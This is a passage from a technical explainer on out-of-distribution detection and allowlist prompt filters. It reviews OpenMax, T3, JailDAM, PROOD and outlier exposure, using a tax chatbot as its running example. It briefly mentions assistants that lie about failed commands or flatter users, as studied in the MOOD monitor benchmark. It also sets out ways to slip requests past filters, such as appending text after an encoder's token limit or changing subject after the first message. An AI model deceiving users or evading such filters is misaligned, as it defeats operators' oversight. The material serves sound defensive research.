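*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) adapted distance scores to large image classifiers. These networks normally end with softmax, a function that turns their class scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the known classes. A known class therefore gets the highest probability even when the image belongs to none of them. Other researchers had already produced meaningless "fooling" images that networks assigned to a class with near certainty. The paper replaces softmax with OpenMax, which works in four steps.

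1. It collects the class scores for every training image that the network classified correctly, and averages them within each class. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, each image gives a list of 1,000 scores, called its activation vector.
2. For each class, it measures how far the training images lie from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the top 20 in their experiments). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, uses this family of curves for such tails.
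3. For a new image, it looks at the highest-scoring classes, for example the top ten. The fitted curves convert the image's distance from each average into a probability that it is an outlier. The higher this probability, the more of the class's score OpenMax transfers to an extra class called "unknown".
4. It applies softmax to all 1,001 scores, and rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

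Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from the known classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. With the best threshold for each method, OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images than softmax did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It also beat the 1-vs-set machine, with an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) of 0.595 against 0.407.

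The method still depends partly on negative examples, since Bendale and Boult suggest choosing its settings by a search over training images plus a sample of open-set images. They also acknowledge that an unknown class closely related to a known one, such as another kind of shark, may produce an activation vector too similar to the known class's to reject.

### Bounded in which space?

Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding OpenMax limits open space risk "in the AV feature space", the space of activation vectors. Softmax has no such limit even there, because raising the largest class score always raises that class's probability, however far the vector moves from the training data. The theorem does not cover the space of images, and it gives no error rate in either space. Bendale and Boult defend their choice of space by arguing that pixel distance is the wrong measure, since an attacker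 can change an image almost invisibly and still alter its classification.

A region that is bounded in feature space can be unbounded in input space, because a network can map many inputs to the same features. Suppose each input has two coordinates and the network keeps only the first. If the filter accepts values from −2 to 2, its region is an interval in feature space but an infinite strip in input space, so it accepts both (0, 0) and (0, 1,000,000).

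Text filters have the same weakness. Some text encoders read only the first 512 tokens, so if the filter accepts a tax question of that length, it also accepts the same question with any request for a Python script added at the end. Many encoders also scale every embedding to length 1. This puts all texts on the surface of one sphere, so even a region that accepts every text is bounded.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

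A filter can fail even when its model loses no information. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a generative model that estimates the density p(x) of a whole image. Glow discards nothing because it is invertible, meaning that it can reconstruct each image exactly from its internal representation. A builder might expect to detect foreign images by their low density.

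The results are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model typically assigns an image of a house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the kind of photograph it was trained on. A filter that rejected low-density images would reject the photographs before the house numbers.

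Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same effect, and stopping Glow's training early did not prevent it. Reversing the rule does not fix the problem, because the effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model's density. To see how variance can produce such a gap, suppose allowed inputs have 100 coordinates, each following N(0,1), and foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Allowed inputs then lie about 10 from the centre and foreign ones about 5, so the density of the allowed class is typically about 10¹⁶ times as high at a foreign input as at an allowed one. A better model would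 not help, because this is already the exact density. The Mahalanobis distance fails in the same way, since here it equals the distance from the centre.

One response is to test for typicality, rejecting inputs that are unusually close to the centre as well as those unusually far from it. Prompt filters such as Trust The Typical build on this idea. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different decisions, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

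The same paper argues that density is the wrong quantity in any case, because the density-ratio rule needs q(x) as well as p(x). In its example, allowed inputs follow N(0,1) and outsiders follow N(2,1). The true density of the allowed class ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks them by x alone and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The researchers found a similar pattern in the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they replaced a well-fitted covariance matrix with a cruder one, the model fit the allowed images less well but detected outsiders better.

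### Features that leave out the difference

Most distance scores use features from a classifier. Those features are trained to tell the known classes apart, so they may lack the information that would reveal an outsider. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the allowed images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats because the network had never been trained to distinguish the two.

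With ImageNet classifiers, they separated two sources of error. To find out how much information the features still held, they trained a linear classifier on features from both allowed images and outsiders, which a real builder could not do. Even this classifier made mistakes on difficult outsiders, and they treat those mistakes as a floor for any method that uses the same features. (A nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better, so the floor is approximate.)

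The other source was irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions also required outsider data, and the directions differ from one outsider dataset to the next.

The overlap shrank only slowly as models got larger. On a hard set of unfamiliar objects, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from overlapping features.

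Confidence scores have the same limit as a reject option, because they measure doubt about which known class is right. In tests of 14 image classifiers, confidence thresholds that passed 95% of the allowed images also admitted, on average, more than 60% of the images from outside the allowed set.

They found the same with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another admitted over 92% of the examples from QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. It also admitted over 95% of the examples from SNLI. That is less of a failure, because SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so a builder might well want to admit it.

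Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty in a model's parameters, and some detectors use that uncertainty as a warning sign. More allowed data reduces this uncertainty and so weakens the warning. In one of the paper's experiments, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### How far a better classifier helps

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Open-Set Recognition*. Across the standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques. They also replaced its softmax probability with the maximum logit, the largest class score before softmax, because unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features and softmax removes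 much of the information about feature strength.

On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.830. A leading specialised method also improved with the same training, after which the two methods performed almost equally well on average. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition could therefore have come from better classifiers.

Vaze and colleagues also built harder tests, in which the unknown classes resemble the known ones. For bird species, the improved classifier's AUROC fell from 0.883 on the easy unknowns to 0.793 on the hard ones. For ImageNet, it fell from 0.787 to 0.728. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, so openness, which is based on the number of classes, is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

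The two papers are compatible. Vaze and colleagues show that better classifiers usually reject unknowns better, and the 2025 paper also says that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But it argues that such improvements don't fully solve the problem, and the results on hard unknowns support this.

The correlation is of limited use to a filter with a single allowed class, because with only one class there is no classification accuracy to improve. The tax firm could train a classifier to separate income-tax questions from payroll questions, but the features it learns might not help identify a question about hockey as outside the allowed class. A general text encoder would probably work better, because it has at least learned from text about both tax and hockey.

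Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, combine a classifier's confidence with a distance. For each known class, they record the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of every feature φ_d, using only correctly classified training images. For a new image, they take the winning class, add up the deviations in standard units and divide the logit z by the sum:

s = Σ |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d, and score = z / s

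The filter rejects images with low scores. The method needs no negative examples, no choice of distance and no tail fit. Rabinowitz and colleagues criticise tail fitting because a single mislabelled example can dominate the fit.

They describe their rule as consistent with formal open-set theory, but it does not always close the region. The logit is a linear function of the features, so in some directions it grows in proportion to distance, as s does, and the ratio levels off at a positive value. If the threshold is below that value, the accepted region extends without limit even in feature space.

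GHOST nevertheless performs well. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it with four sets of unknown images on a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The last two columns of the table show the share of unknown images admitted at a threshold that keeps 95% of the classifier's original accuracy.

| Unknown images | AUROC, GHOST | AUROC, softmax | Admitted, GHOST | Admitted, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
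| Other ImageNet classes, easy | 0.84 | 0.80 | 48% | 53% |
| Other ImageNet classes, hard | 0.81 | 0.75 | 53% | 64% |
| NINCO (screened to exclude ImageNet objects) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 35% | 51% |
| OpenImage-O (from a public image database) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 17% | 39% |

GHOST beats softmax on every set but still admits between a sixth and a half of the unknown images. It admits about a third on NINCO, which is perhaps the fairest comparison because it excludes images that overlap with the known classes.

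Averages can also hide large differences between the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much correct acceptance varied between classes at a threshold that admits 10% of the unknowns. On NINCO, the standard deviation was 21% of the mean for GHOST and 45% for softmax. At a firm that sorts customer questions by type, an uneven filter might pass nearly all the income-tax questions and block many of the payroll ones.

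## Prompt filters trained only on allowed text

Prompt filters can use the same closed regions, drawn around the embeddings of allowed prompts.

### Similarity to a list of allowed phrases

The simplest version needs only a few allowed phrases. *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a guide to one such filter from the software company WSO2, gives an example with four: "write code", "debug this function", "explain this algorithm" and "help with programming". The filter forwards a prompt to the language model only if it is similar enough to the allowed phrases, with a threshold of 0.60.

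The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and a:

cos(x, a) = x·a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cos), so a similarity of 0.60 corresponds to a distance of about 0.89. A filter that admits whatever is close enough to one of four allowed phrases is therefore a nearest-neighbour detector with four training examples.

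Four examples represent only a small part of what users may ask about coding. The coding question "Why does my loop never end?" shares no words with any of them, and "Write a code of conduct for our tennis club", which isn't about coding, begins much like the first example. The effect of a threshold also depends on the encoder. E5's similarities mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0 even for unrelated texts, so a threshold of 0.60 would admit nearly everything. WSO2's example configuration reads only the first message in a request, so a user could open with a coding question and then change the subject.

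### The case for typicality

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the short list with about 40,000 safe prompts. Its filter, T3, adapts a method for images introduced in *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). T3 is meant to block harmful prompts, not to keep a chatbot on one subject, but it has the form of an allowlist filter because it learns only from prompts it should admit.

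The T3 paper argues that filters trained to recognise known harms fail on new attacks, as denylists do. T3 instead tests whether a prompt resembles typical safe use. This assumes that safe prompts, though varied, occupy a concentrated region of embedding space, and that harmful prompts fall outside it because adversarial prompts "must deviate from natural language patterns to exploit model vulnerabilities". If both assumptions are true, the filter can catch new kinds of attack without having seen examples of them.

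To test the first premise, they measured how far 10,000 safe prompts lay from their average in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The distances closely followed the pattern expected of a normal distribution, with 90% of the prompts in a thin shell around the centre. If each of the 1,024 coordinates follows N(0,1), 90% of points lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre. But a thin shell in so many dimensions can still contain a great many other texts, so the second premise needs separate evidence.

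### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 passes each prompt through three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1. It draws a ball around every safe reference prompt that reaches the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts, so the balls are smaller where safe prompts are closer together. T3 also draws a ball around each new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch.

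With m reference prompts, each encoder then yields four statistics for a new prompt:

| Statistic | Value for a new prompt | Depends on the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain it, divided by km | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside its own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | Yes |

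If the tax firm used T3, a question about mileage would probably fall inside the balls around several earlier mileage questions. A hockey question would fall outside every ball and score 0 for precision and density.

T3 computes four statistics from each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It learns how these numbers vary among safe prompts by fitting either a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine. It rejects prompts whose numbers are unlikely under the fitted model.

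### Results on both sides

Ganguly and colleagues define their main error rate as the share of safe prompts blocked when T3 catches 95% of the harmful ones. Their figures fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts admitted when 95% of the safe ones pass. In one test, the reported rate of 4.35% equals 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In another, the rate of 22.17% equals 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The table therefore uses the second definition. Each range covers the two versions of T3.

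| Source of harmful text | AUROC | Harmful text admitted when 95% of safe prompts pass |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 0.92–0.97 | 17–21% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreak prompts) | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts worded much like safe ones) | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

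T3 is excellent on the first row and close to useless on the last. On OffensEval, the best of the other systems was Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, with 52%, but it slightly beat T3 on Civil Comments, admitting 14%. On XSTest, DuoGuard, a small classifier trained on harmful examples, reached an AUROC of 0.84.

T3 needs few examples. Its AUROC approached 0.9 with about 1,000 safe prompts, which a small firm could collect from its own logs.

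The paper's most relevant result for the tax firm comes from a test it describes only briefly. The allowed class was mathematics problems, and the negatives were texts on subjects such as philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly all methods did extremely well, including simple ones that failed at detecting harmful text. Rejecting requests on distant subjects may therefore not require a method as elaborate as T3. The test did not cover nearby subjects, such as physics for a mathematics filter or bookkeeping for a tax filter.

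### Safe prompts and harmful texts from different places

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from public collections of chatbot instructions, and the harmful texts came from other sources. A tweet differs from an instruction in length, spelling and purpose, whether or not it is offensive. A filter that rejected every tweet would score almost perfectly on OffensEval, and only a set of harmless tweets would reveal the mistake.

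The same problem affects the multilingual results. T3's AUROC stayed near 0.98 across the 14 languages of one toxic-text benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to a geometric signature of harm that all languages share. They trained T3 on English. To test each language, they took harmful prompts from that language but safe prompts from a single general collection, so a filter that rejected all Japanese would also do well on the Japanese test. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because T3 did equally well on the English part.

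WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts labelled for both harm and adversarial style. The T3 evaluation used its usual instructions as the safe examples, rather than WildGuardMix's own harmless prompts, and counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless. This setup rewards a filter for rejecting odd wording. T3 still admitted between 24% and 38% of the adversarial prompts.

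Two tests drew both the safe and the unsafe text from one source. The first used hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people preferred one reply to the other. T3 and every other method did little better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because even the preferred replies contain a lot of profanity and the two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words. That explanation is reasonable, but their appendix lists hh-rlhf as the source of a quarter of the safe training prompts for the toxicity tests, so the reference set for those tests was probably not entirely safe.

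The second was OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, along with toxic prompts on similar subjects. T3 did well, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, and admitted 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. This is the best evidence that it detects more than a dataset's style. But for this test, T3 was trained on 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, so a builder would have to collect similar borderline examples to expect the same performance. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, admitted only 15% of the toxic prompts without that training.

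### Dependence on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts T3 scores at the same time. Suppose the tax firm has 20,000 reference questions and scores new prompts in batches of 1,000, with k = 5. One batch contains a prompt about hockey and 999 ordinary tax questions.

The ball around the hockey question extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour among those 999 tax questions, so it reaches well into the region they occupy. The reference questions come from the same source as the 999, so each has a 5 in 1,000 chance of falling inside the ball, which contains 100 of them on average. A ball around a tax question also contains 100 on average, because the calculation does not depend on where the ball is centred. Recall and coverage therefore provide no evidence against a lone outsider.

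If the batch contains 200 similar hockey questions, the five nearest neighbours of each are other hockey questions. The balls shrink, no tax question falls inside them, and both statistics drop to zero, which is how they detect groups of outsiders.

A formula in the T3 paper's appendix shows what is happening. In large samples, the expected share of reference prompts inside the ball around a new prompt y is approximately

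(k / n) × p(y) / g(y)

where n is the size of the batch, p is the density of safe prompts and g is the density of the batch. This is the density-ratio rule with the batch in place of the sampled negatives. T3 trains only on safe text, but at test time it uses an unlabelled sample that already contains the negatives.

In a separate experiment on four test sets, the full method admitted between 0.1% and 1.6% of the harmful texts. When it used only precision and density, which can be computed for a single prompt, it admitted between 21% and 35%. The second range is a better guide for a firm that checks requests one by one.

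Test batches also contain far more harmful text than most live traffic. Toxic prompts made up 29% of the OR-Bench test. Another test used HILL, an attack that rewords harmful requests as a student's questions. The attacks made up 16% of the prompts, and T3 caught 44 of the 46. Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it checked text in batches of 32 and slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. Those runs measured only speed, and detection could be worse in such small batches.

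T3's results also depend on its encoder. In tests with larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of OffensEval texts that T3 admitted rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%, although Ganguly and colleagues present T3 in their conference slides as future-proof because it can adopt better encoders as they appear. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of T3.

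### Harmful prompts that look typical

The T3 paper contains evidence against its own second premise. Ganguly and colleagues applied ordinary distance scores to the embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails (another set of harmful prompts) and 0.23 on XSTest. An AUROC of 0.23 means the harmful prompt looked more typical than the safe one in 77% of random harmful-safe pairs. A nearest-neighbour score also had an AUROC below 0.5 on all three sets.

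They treat these results as a weakness of the older detectors, but the results also show that harmful prompts can be close to safe ones. A request to outline a plan for stealing from a charity is short, grammatical and worded like thousands of harmless instructions. The older detectors may fail for the same reason that the image model Glow rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those it was trained on.

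The premise is more plausible for attacks that add gibberish or elaborate role-play to a request, because the added text has an unusual form. A plainly worded harmful request is unusual only in its purpose, which may barely affect its embedding.

An allowlist filter for tax questions doesn't need to assume that disallowed prompts are unusual English. Hockey questions are typical English, but they are far from a reference set that contains only tax questions. The firm using the filter worries instead that it will reject allowed questions because they are unusual.

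Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with a benchmark called MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow dataset, then tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour missing from that dataset, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. To catch more of these, they added the score of a detector fitted only to safe conversations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also tested 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

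| Monitor | Unfamiliar bad behaviour caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model) | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding both detectors raised the catch rate by a useful 7 percentage points, to 45.7%. With the right detector, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without a detector. But the Mahalanobis detector also flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, although translation had not made any of them harmful.

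Missed detections were just as serious a problem. Adding the Mahalanobis detector increased the monitor's catch rate for conversations with insecure code from zero to only 1.8%. Perplexity did poorly when an assistant lied about a failed command, because only a few words were out of place and averaging over the whole conversation hid them. A long tax question with one sentence asking for a poem could pass a perplexity filter for the same reason.

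Feng and colleagues regard the false alarms as easy to fix, since 20 examples removed most of them, but the builder has to know which harmless variation to add. The tax firm could add questions in Spanish if it expects Spanish-speaking customers, but the first customer to write in Swahili might still get a refusal.

### Adding a policy or a response

A prompt's distance from allowed text doesn't show why it is different, so some filters add another source of information. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a written policy. Its filter protects models that read both images and text, and trains on safe inputs plus a list of unsafe concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the concepts from the policy, 40 for each category of harm. The concepts for privacy violations include "data breaches" and "tracking pixels".

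JailDAM computes how similar an input is to each concept and passes these similarities through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on safe inputs, it should reconstruct their similarities well and make larger errors on harmful ones. The filter rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. The policy thus focuses the filter on differences that matter for safety, whereas a plain distance score responds to any difference in the embedding.

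Across three collections of attacks, JailDAM reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the next best method. Part of that score comes from updating the filter during the test by replacing rarely used concepts with features of new inputs. In a separate comparison, updating raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the collection. Like T3, JailDAM therefore learns from the traffic it filters. All its safe test inputs came from a single benchmark of ordinary questions about images, while many of the attacks hide written instructions inside pictures, so the safe inputs and the attacks differ in appearance as well as intent.

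*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses the model's response as well as the prompt. "How can I kill a child" might be a threat or a programmer's question about stopping a child process (a program started by another program). The response usually shows how the model understood the question. It can also help when an attacker has padded the prompt with junk text, since the response normally doesn't contain that text.

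PROOD trains on examples that fit a label and examples that don't, so it is not a one-class filter. For a label such as "harmful or illegal", a language model writes 200 prompts of each kind and then answers them all. The filter joins the embeddings of each prompt and its response, fits one normal distribution to each group, and compares the likelihood of a new pair under the two distributions. On AdvBench, PROOD achieved an F-measure of 0.934, against 0.731 for cosine distance to similar groups of examples, though the harmless prompts again came from another dataset. On OR-Bench, which supplied both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the scores were 0.927 and 0.744.

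PROOD evaluates the reply as it is generated, so the tax firm would have to pay to generate the start of a poem before rejecting the request. The filter updates its estimate after each token and stops once the probability that the label applies is above 99% or below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, PROOD admits the request, as a denylist would.

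## Negatives borrowed from other datasets

Filters that learn only from allowed text flag anything unusual, even when it is on topic. A builder can instead train the filter on examples of what to reject, and the easiest source is a dataset that someone else has collected. Computer-vision researchers used such negatives in the 1990s to train programs to find faces in photographs.

### Hard negative mining

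Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, built a detector that moved a 19-by-19-pixel window across an image at many scales and classified each window as a face or a non-face. They modelled faces from about 1,000 photographs. The non-faces included everything else a camera can record, such as foliage, brickwork or half an ear.

Non-faces were easy to collect. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 287,000 windows of this size at a single scale, and if nobody is in the picture, all of them are non-faces. But most show sky or wall, which teach the detector little, and there are too many to train on. Sung and Poggio therefore used the detector's own mistakes to choose the negatives. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, describe the method, which most researchers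 now call hard negative mining:

1. Train the detector on all the faces and a small random set of non-faces.
2. Run it on a larger collection of images and record its false alarms.
3. Add the false alarms to the negatives and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In terms of the density-ratio rule, each round adds negatives where the current filter wrongly accepts. Random sampling would rarely reach those places.

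One version of this loop drops negatives that the detector already rejects by a wide margin and adds those that it doesn't. For support vector machines, this provably ends with the same detector as training on the entire collection. The proof covers only the collection, so if none of the photographs shows a doll, the detector may still mistake dolls for faces. Shrivastava and colleagues note that no such proof exists for other models, and that builders usually run the loop only once for them.

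They also adapted the method to deep networks, which are too slow to retrain from scratch in every round. Their version takes two images at a time, computes the network's loss on all roughly 4,000 candidate regions, removes near-duplicates, and trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

Mining becomes harder as the detector improves. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) points out that modern detectors raise few false alarms, so finding new ones means searching a great many images. The paper's method looks for them in video, where an object detected in one frame but not in the frames before and after is often a false alarm.

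The tax firm could run its filter on a million posts from a general web forum and add to its negatives the ones the filter wrongly admits. But some of the admitted posts would be real tax questions. Someone would have to read the admitted posts and remove those questions before the firm trained on the rest, or the filter would learn to reject questions from the firm's own customers.

### Outlier exposure

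With a broad enough collection, a builder may not need to search for mistakes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on a large auxiliary dataset of outliers, in the hope that they would also detect kinds of outliers they had not seen. The method, called outlier exposure, minimises a sum:

average of L(f(x), y) over allowed examples + λ × average of L_OE(f(x′)) over outliers

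Here f is the model, L is the loss for its original task, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the outliers. For a classifier with k known classes, where f_c is the probability it gives to class c, the outlier loss is

L_OE(f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′)

This loss is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.3. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the loss is 6.1. Training thus pushes the network toward equal class probabilities on outliers, and the filter rejects any input whose highest class probability is low.

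Hendrycks and colleagues took networks already trained on the known classes and trained them a little further with outliers. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, for CIFAR and from Wikipedia sentences for the text datasets. None of the test negatives came from the outlier datasets. The table shows the share of allowed inputs blocked when the threshold catches 95% of the image negatives and 90% of the text negatives.

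| Allowed class | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (short questions) | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The improvement was large in every case, and some of it carried over to inputs very different from the outliers used in training. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at rejecting emojis.

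The result for TREC may be too good to be typical. TREC consists of questions and Wikipedia mostly of statements, so the network could reduce its loss by rejecting anything that isn't a question. A filter that used this rule would let hockey questions through to a tax chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this kind of problem when they didn't process the outlier text to resemble the allowed text more closely. The network could find easy cues, and detection was significantly worse.

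They also tried outlier exposure on PixelCNN++, a generative model that, like Glow, gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. They penalised the model whenever an outlier's density was not well below that of an allowed image. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758, so the model now usually gave house numbers a lower density than allowed images. But a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers still blocked 87% of the allowed images.

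### Avoiding a single background class

Many object detectors use borrowed negatives more directly, by adding a "background" class to the known ones. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) object in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that this forces the network to put all unknown inputs into one region of its feature space, however little they have in common. Their entropic open-set loss instead trains the network to give the negatives equal probabilities across the known classes, with the same formula that outlier exposure uses for classifiers.

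Their objectosphere loss also exaggerates the tendency of unfamiliar inputs to produce weaker features, and so shorter feature vectors. If F(x) is the feature vector of x, it adds one of two terms to the entropic loss:

λ × max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for an allowed example, and λ × ‖F(x)‖² for a negative

Training penalizes the network when an allowed example has a feature vector shorter than ξ or a negative example has one longer than zero.

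In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits, the training negatives were Latin letters, and the unknown inputs were characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In another, the known classes came from CIFAR-10, the training negatives were half of CIFAR-100's broad categories, and the unknown inputs were either the other half or house numbers. The table shows the share of allowed images that the network accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unknown images.

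| Training method | Devanagari | Other half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 8% | 23% | 46% |
| Background class | 75% | 34% | 48% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 96% | 35% | 43% |
| Objectosphere loss | 97% | 36% | 51% |

On Devanagari, the new losses are clearly better than a background class. On CIFAR-10 they are only slightly better, and on house numbers the entropic loss does worse than training without any negatives. Multiplying each score by the length of the feature vector raised the objectosphere results to 43% and 55%, but a filter that loses about half of its allowed inputs is still not usable.

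Dhamija and colleagues also found that a digit classifier trained with letters as negatives learned to reject photographs, but one trained with photographs as negatives did not learn to reject letters. Photographs look so different from digits that almost any boundary separates the two.

Neither loss works for a filter with only one known class. Softmax over a single class always gives it a probability of 1, so the entropic loss on a negative is zero whatever the network does. The tax firm would have to divide its tax questions into several classes, or train an ordinary two-class classifier on tax questions and borrowed negatives.

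### How few outliers can be enough

Two-class classifiers need surprisingly few outliers in some image tests. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the allowed class, with the other 29 as test negatives. The training outliers were photographs from ImageNet categories outside these 30. With only 64 of them, an ordinary classifier beat the best earlier method. By the time of a larger study, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), another method had raised the record to an AUROC of 0.916, and a classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat it. With the full outlier collection, the classifier reached 0.977.

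They compared this classifier with one that draws a closed region. The second method maps each input x to a vector φ(x) and minimises

‖φ(x)‖² for an allowed example, and −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier

Training moves allowed examples towards the origin and outliers away from it, and the filter rejects inputs that lie too far out. On ImageNet, this closed-region method did better than the ordinary classifier with fewer than about 32 outliers, and slightly worse with more.

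In the most extreme test, the training set contained a single outlier. The best outlier gave the closed-region method an average AUROC of 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes. For the ordinary classifier, the best outlier gave 0.755 and the worst gave 0.263, far below chance. Someone building a filter could not have picked the best outlier, because Liznerski and colleagues found it by searching for the image that gave the highest score on the test data.

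Ruff and colleagues suggest that even a few photographs work well as negatives because each one contains textures, edges and shapes at many scales, and so provides many examples of what the allowed class is not. When they blurred 64 outliers to remove the fine detail, performance dropped quickly. A one-line chat message may provide fewer such examples.

The tests were also favourable to the method. The outliers, the allowed images and the test negatives were all photographs from ImageNet, so the few outliers used were the same kind of picture as the test negatives. Liznerski and colleagues found that outliers helped less in two situations. When the allowed class combined all but one of the classes, the filter needed more outliers to perform well. When the task was to find small defects in manufactured goods, such as damaged screws, random photographs hardly helped. The closed-region method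 reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on that task, against about 0.99 for a leading specialised method. The tax firm might face both difficulties, because its customers ask many kinds of tax questions and a bookkeeping question can differ from them only subtly.

### Number of examples and number of kinds

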